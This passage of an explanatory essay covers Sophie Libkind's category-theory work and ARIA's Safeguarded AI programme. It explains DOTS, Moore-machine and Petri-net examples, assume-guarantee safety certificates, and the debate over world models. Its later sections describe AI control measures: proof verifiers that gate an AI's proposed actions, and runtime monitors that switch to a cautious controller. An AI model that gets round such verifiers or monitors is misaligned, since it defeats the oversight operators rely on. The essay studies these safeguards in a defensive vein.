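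Running the interview on a person means following the two trees side by side until the interview ends. Alice, who never wants tea, hears two questions, while Bob, who declines at first out of politeness and then accepts, hears three. Other researchers had already described this kind of interaction. Libkind and Spivak give a simpler construction for polynomials and prove that, with it, running a pattern on one piece of matter and then on another gives the same result as running it on the two combined.

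In an exhaustive run-off, voters choose among the candidates, the least popular drop out, and the process repeats until one is left. Dividing the same voters into districts can change the winner. Libkind and Spivak propose defining gerrymandering as this failure of a voting scheme to compose.

In slides for the Air Force, also on the Topos Institute site, Spivak presents the result as a way to model language as a relationship between program and machine. The model captures part of what Libkind wanted in 2023. The same instructions lead to different results with Alice and Bob, and the interviewer responds to what they say. But whoever writes the interview has to include every question in advance, so if no question covers caffeine, the interview can't reveal that Bob can't drink it. The model also doesn't rank one run above another, a limitation it shares with the coarse-graining map.

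Their model of tic-tac-toe players who learn comes a little closer. After a win, a player adds a point to the score of each move it made, which makes it more likely to choose those moves again. Players improve with experience, but only because the rules determine who won.

*A polynomial account of Bayesian update* (2024), Libkind's last post for the Topos Institute, also with Spivak, applies polynomial functors to learning from evidence. In its example, a friend's coin is either fair or certain to land heads, and the observer gives the second possibility a probability of 0.1. One toss of heads raises that probability to about 0.18, and a toss of tails would reduce it to zero. If the observer starts out certain that the coin always lands heads, a toss of tails makes the calculation divide by zero. Libkind and Spivak's version then returns an explicit error.

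A similar error can occur when working with other people. Somebody who has completely ruled out what a client wants can't learn it by updating on what the client tells them, and has to reconsider their assumptions instead. The post doesn't draw this parallel, but it presents mathematics as a way to make assumptions visible so that people can negotiate about them. That helps with communication, Libkind's first condition for trust. She doesn't appear to have published a formal account of the second, shared context.

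In the September 2026 essay *Who cares about a computation?*, Spivak returns to what formal models leave out, arguing that Turing modelled computation but not care. In Spivak's account, people select the problems worth solving through care, which is guided by the thing itself rather than by any metric.

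## The double operadic theory of systems and Safeguarded AI

In *Trustworthy Reification*, Libkind focused on what a written specification leaves out. Safeguarded AI, the programme she worked on next, depends on people writing specifications precisely enough for software to check.

The design comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose first author, David Dalrymple, directed the programme until 2026. An AI proposes a design or an action. A world model describes mathematically how the proposal would affect the outside world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the proposal meets the specification in the model. In the power grid example, the AI would supply a controller and a proof that it keeps the grid stable, and the operators would switch it on only if the proof passed. They wouldn't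 have to trust the AI, because the verifier would check the proof, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

The theory area, TA1.1, had to supply the languages for all this. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the theory teams, people, and later AI systems, would use these languages to write world models, specifications, neural network controllers and proofs. The teams had to define which expressions are valid in each language and exactly what those expressions mean. ARIA wanted the result as a single document about as long as a dissertation.

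ARIA listed 22 projects in this area. Myers led the one at Topos Research UK, the institute's British branch, with a team of Libkind, Spivak, Owen Lynch and Fairbanks. They wanted experts and software to build a model of an AI's surroundings together, in a form others could audit.

On her MATS mentor page, Libkind describes her role co-leading TA1.1 as coordinating research and development on a framework for modelling, specification and verification. The teams' work ranged from Petri nets to type theory. There seems to be no public account of how she and Myers divided the work, or of any project she supervised through MATS.

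### Agreeing on what a system is

Libkind had already run into the problem of incompatible formalisms in April 2024, at the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop. Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk there on the good regulator theorem, which is about when a controller has to contain a model of what it controls. That afternoon a small group, including Libkind, wrote down all his key words and symbols and went through them slowly. Virgo had been thinking of his symbols as sets and functions, but one listener was translating them into fibrations and another into polynomial functors.

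In her post for the Topos Institute, *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, Libkind argues that these differences had made every conversation "secretly a heated negotiation about ontology", or about what the words meant. She was happy to negotiate the meaning of "boundary", the subject of the workshop, but not the meanings of prerequisites such as "system". She proposed that the organisers of the next workshop fix those meanings in advance. Participants could change them later only if they had a proof that the change was necessary, "or at least slightly more than just a vibe".

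She proposed definitions from Myers's systems theory. They treat interfaces, systems and interactions much as her earlier work with operads did, but use a double operad, which also includes maps. These definitions don't include states or time, so they are very general but couldn't yet express the ideas in Virgo's talk. Libkind listed state spaces, time and "part of a system" among the ideas the group still had to define. She also suggested more concrete starting points, such as directed wiring diagrams.

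### Systems, interactions and maps

*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (2025) develops this approach into a full framework, DOTS. Libkind and Myers define a "systems theory" as a set of answers to a few questions: what the systems and interfaces are, how systems interact, and what counts as a map from one system to another. A map can be a simulation or a simplification. It can also pick out a behavior, such as a steady state, or show that a system has some property, such as stability.

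Earlier frameworks handled only some of this. Ordinary operads combine systems but have no maps between those systems. Baez and others added maps, but only between systems with the same interface, which rules out many useful ones. Kenny Courser's thesis allowed the interfaces to differ, but it used "process theories", in which every system has an input side and an output side. This is awkward for two models that share a rabbit population, where neither side is the input. Process theories also obscure the composition pattern, which Libkind and Myers wanted to keep as an object in its own right.

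Their solution uses a double category, which has objects, horizontal and vertical arrows, and squares bounded by four arrows. The objects are interfaces, the horizontal arrows are interactions, and the vertical arrows are maps between interfaces. A square shows that two interactions are compatible with the maps between their interfaces. A system is a horizontal arrow from a blank starting object to the system's interface, so putting it into an interaction means joining two arrows end to end. A map between systems is a square, and placing it beside a square for the interaction produces a map between the composite systems.

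The paper works through two main examples.

| | Open Petri nets | Moore machines |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A set of ports | A set of possible inputs and a set of possible outputs |
| System | A Petri net with each port attached to a place | States, a rule for updating them, and a rule for the output |
| Interaction | Joining ports, as in an undirected wiring diagram | Sending outputs to inputs, as in a directed wiring diagram |
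| System map | Sends places to places and transitions to transitions | Sends states to states and respects both rules |

For Petri nets, Libkind and Myers build the SIR model by joining a net for infection to a net for recovery at the infected population. They then map it to a model in which people who recover can catch the disease again, sending both "susceptible" and "recovered" to "susceptible". They describe this map as an abstraction that keeps the overall dynamics. Any sequence of infections and recoveries in the first model is also possible in the second, but the map does not keep the dynamics once rates are included. Under mass action, the infection always dies out in the SIR model but can persist indefinitely in the second.

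A Moore machine is a discrete system whose output depends only on its current state. In the paper's example, a machine with states 0 and 1 flips on input 1 and stays put on input 0. If one such machine's output feeds a second, and the first receives a steady input of 1, the pair counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and starts again, with the first machine holding the ones digit in binary and the second the twos. (It can't be paused by switching the input to 0, because the second machine keeps flipping if the first has stopped at 1.)

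Libkind and Myers describe how a machine behaves over time using a "timeline" machine, whose states are the integers and which moves up by one at each tick. A map from the timeline to another machine assigns one of that machine's states to every moment, so it is a trajectory. If the four-state counter outputs only whether the count is odd or even, the trajectories starting at 0 and 2 produce the same outputs.

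### Doctrines

Libkind and Myers also wanted to avoid building every systems theory by hand. They use what they call a doctrine, a recipe that turns a small amount of data into a whole systems theory. Their doctrine of generalized Moore machines, for example, requires a definition of a change of state. If a change is a next state, the recipe gives ordinary Moore machines. If a change is a probability distribution over next states, it gives a kind of Markov process, and if a change is a velocity, it gives a system of differential equations.

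Other doctrines cover systems that share variables and systems that join by gluing ports, such as Petri nets and stock-and-flow diagrams. A suitable translation between two sets of starting data gives a translation between the resulting systems theories, so mathematicians don't need a new proof for each pair. Libkind and Myers kept the definition of a doctrine minimal because they wanted to organise examples rather than create a new object of study.

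Despite the name "double operadic", the paper works with symmetric monoidal loose right modules, which are easier to construct, and leaves their exact relationship to double operads as a conjecture. Later work has started to build on the paper. In *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), Myers and his co-authors credit it with resolving a "strictness" problem in the theory, and Nachmany's Topos seminar *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (2026) connected the theory to categorical logic.

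### Joining steady states and safety certificates

The following example is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Machine $B$ has a number $b$ as its state, machine $A$ has a number $a$, and each outputs its state. $B$ has no input, and its output feeds $A$. At every step,

$$b \mapsto \frac{b+4}{2}, \qquad a \mapsto \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

$B$ is steady only at 4, where it outputs 4. $A$ has a steady state for every constant input, and for input 4 that state is 4, so $a = 4$, $b = 4$ is a steady state of the whole. $A$ is also steady at 2 when its input is 2, but its input is 4 when $B$ is steady, so with $a = 2$ and $b = 4$ the next value of $a$ is 3.

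In DOTS, each steady state is a map from a machine with only one state. The map to $B$ picks out the state 4 and, at the interface, the output 4. The map to $A$ picks out the state 4 and the input 4. These values match on the wire, so there is a compatible square for the interaction, and placing the squares side by side gives a map that picks out the steady state of the whole system. For $A$'s steady state at 2, the wire would have to carry both 2 and 4, so no such square exists. The heated room and its thermostat had no steady state because every candidate failed this test.

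Safety certificates join in much the same way. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer certifies each part on the assumption that its inputs stay within some limits, and in return guarantees something about its outputs. Myers (2025), in *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning*, presented the algebra of such certificates. Libkind and Myers had listed this as future work in their paper, and Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, worked it out in detail. Let $\varphi$ define the safe states of a Moore machine, $\alpha$ the assumption about its input $i$, and $\gamma$ the guarantee about its output. If $u$ is the update rule and $r$ the output rule, the certificate requires

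$$\varphi(s) \wedge \alpha(i) \Rightarrow \varphi(u(s,i)), \qquad \varphi(s) \Rightarrow \gamma(r(s)).$$

In other words, a safe state with an acceptable input leads to another safe state, and every safe state gives an acceptable output.

Suppose the engineers want $a$ to stay at or below 6. If $a$ and its input are both at most 6, their average is too, so $A$ is safe on the assumption that its input never exceeds 6. If $b$ is at most 5, its next value is at most 4.5, so $B$ can guarantee an output of at most 5. That guarantee implies $A$'s assumption, so the two certificates can be combined to show that the whole system will stay within these limits if it starts within them, without analysing it as one piece.

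The system may still be safe even if the certificates don't join. An engineer who assumed that $A$'s input never exceeds 4 couldn't use a guarantee that $B$ stays at or below 5. But $B$ also stays at or below 4 if it starts there, so a tighter certificate for $B$ would join with $A$'s.

A second rule in Capucci and Myers uses system maps. If a detailed system maps to a simpler one that has a certificate, the certificate carries back to the detailed system. That could save a lot of work, but the map has to respect the dynamics exactly, and labelling the heated room "cold", "fine" or "warm" doesn't do that.

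Their framework also covers Lyapunov functions for differential equations. A Lyapunov function decreases as a system runs, like the height of a marble settling in a bowl, so mathematicians can use it to prove that the system is stable without solving its equations. Capucci and Myers focus on the algebra and leave practical software for later.

### The programme after 2025

In February 2025 the philosopher David Corfield, whom ARIA also funded, placed DOTS "at the centre of our approach" in his talk *Category-theoretic systems theory*. DOTS became more central that autumn. Baez reported in his November Azimuth post that Dalrymple had cut all but a few teams from the main project and left the rest free to work on whatever they liked. Myers had been supposed to integrate all the teams' formalisms, which Baez thought would have been a huge job. Three parts of the main project remained: software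 for programming with concepts from category theory, DOTS, and example applications.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple from the same month, presents the change as a broadening. General AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw much less value in funding a team to train specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that strand and extended the theory and tools to more uses, including the verification of software and hardware. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Both accounts can be true, since fewer teams were now working on tools with more uses.

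Baez had mixed feelings about this. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (Baez, 2025), he explained that his mathematics for joining models had helped inspire DOTS, and worried that work meant for epidemiology could be used in AI in harmful ways. Matteo Capucci, who works on the programme, replied that category theory is too abstract for anyone to rule out bad uses. He thought mathematicians should encourage good applications, such as balancing electricity grids, and be politically active.

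Dalrymple announced his departure in April 2026, and Nora Ammann took over. In July, on The Cognitive Revolution episode *Alignment with Awakening*, he said he no longer expected governments and companies to agree to use only safe methods. He now hoped that well-behaved AIs would use the programme's tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against dangerous ones. He still expected useful tools by the end of 2027, when the programme ends.

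He also expected the programme's long "thesis" to come out in September 2026. Baez had named Myers, Libkind, Capucci and Jason Brown among its planned authors. As of early December there is no sign that it has appeared, and it isn't clear whether Libkind is still involved.

The plans for TA1.1 suggest what the thesis should contain. In the programme plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann promises a reference definition of the modelling and specification languages and a library of results about composing them. She compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. The 2025 paper falls well short of this, since it has no specification language and leaves certificates for later.

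### The objection about world models

The main objection to the programme is that a proof about a model may not hold for the real system if the model is inaccurate. For example, engineers may have misjudged how a generator in a power grid behaves. DOTS doesn't solve this problem, because an error in one model carries into the combined model even when the models are joined correctly.

Ammann replies, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that a model can be sound without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50, without predicting the temperature itself. If it does stay below 50, engineers can rely on any proof that uses that bound. She also proposes a monitor that would compare the running system with the model and switch to a more cautious controller if the two diverged.

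In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the drafting workshop for the original paper, called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build models that were both sound and precise enough to be useful. He liked the idea of monitoring but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless.

His point about monitoring is wrong. The guarantee holds only if the model is sound, and a monitor can detect when it isn't. In the example of the two machines, a sensor on the wire could check that $A$'s input stays at or below 6. A reading of 7 would show that $B$ or the wire was at fault and that $A$'s certificate no longer applied. Assume-guarantee reasoning helps here because it makes each part's assumptions explicit, so engineers know what to monitor.

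His doubt about whether useful models are feasible is harder to answer. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argued that caution doesn't help much, because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all. To check an AI's code, for instance, a model would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw. A model that can't do this could stay sound by treating all code as dangerous, but then it wouldn't approve any code.

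Dalrymple answered a similar doubt in the July interview by arguing that scientists already have simple, well-tested laws for most of what matters to infrastructure. He also argued that a world model only has to support proofs of claims such as "the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%", not forecast everything.

That is a reasonable answer for power grids and factories, but much less so for anything that depends on how people behave. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. The commenter also asked how much valuable work AI could do if the plan was instead to limit it to tasks where software could verify that an answer was correct and unique. Dalrymple's estimate in July was 5 to 12% of GDP, which he acknowledged was quite restrictive.

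Hatfield-Dodds accepts that the approach suits closed, well-understood domains, so the disagreement is mostly about how far it can go beyond them. Ammann's plan starts with cybersecurity, where the objection has less force because a program is already a formal object, although it still runs on hardware that somebody has to model. DARPA's HACMS programme is a good precedent, because its formally verified software held up under sustained attack by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But the effort of proving software correct grew quickly with its size, and Ammann is counting on AI to change that.
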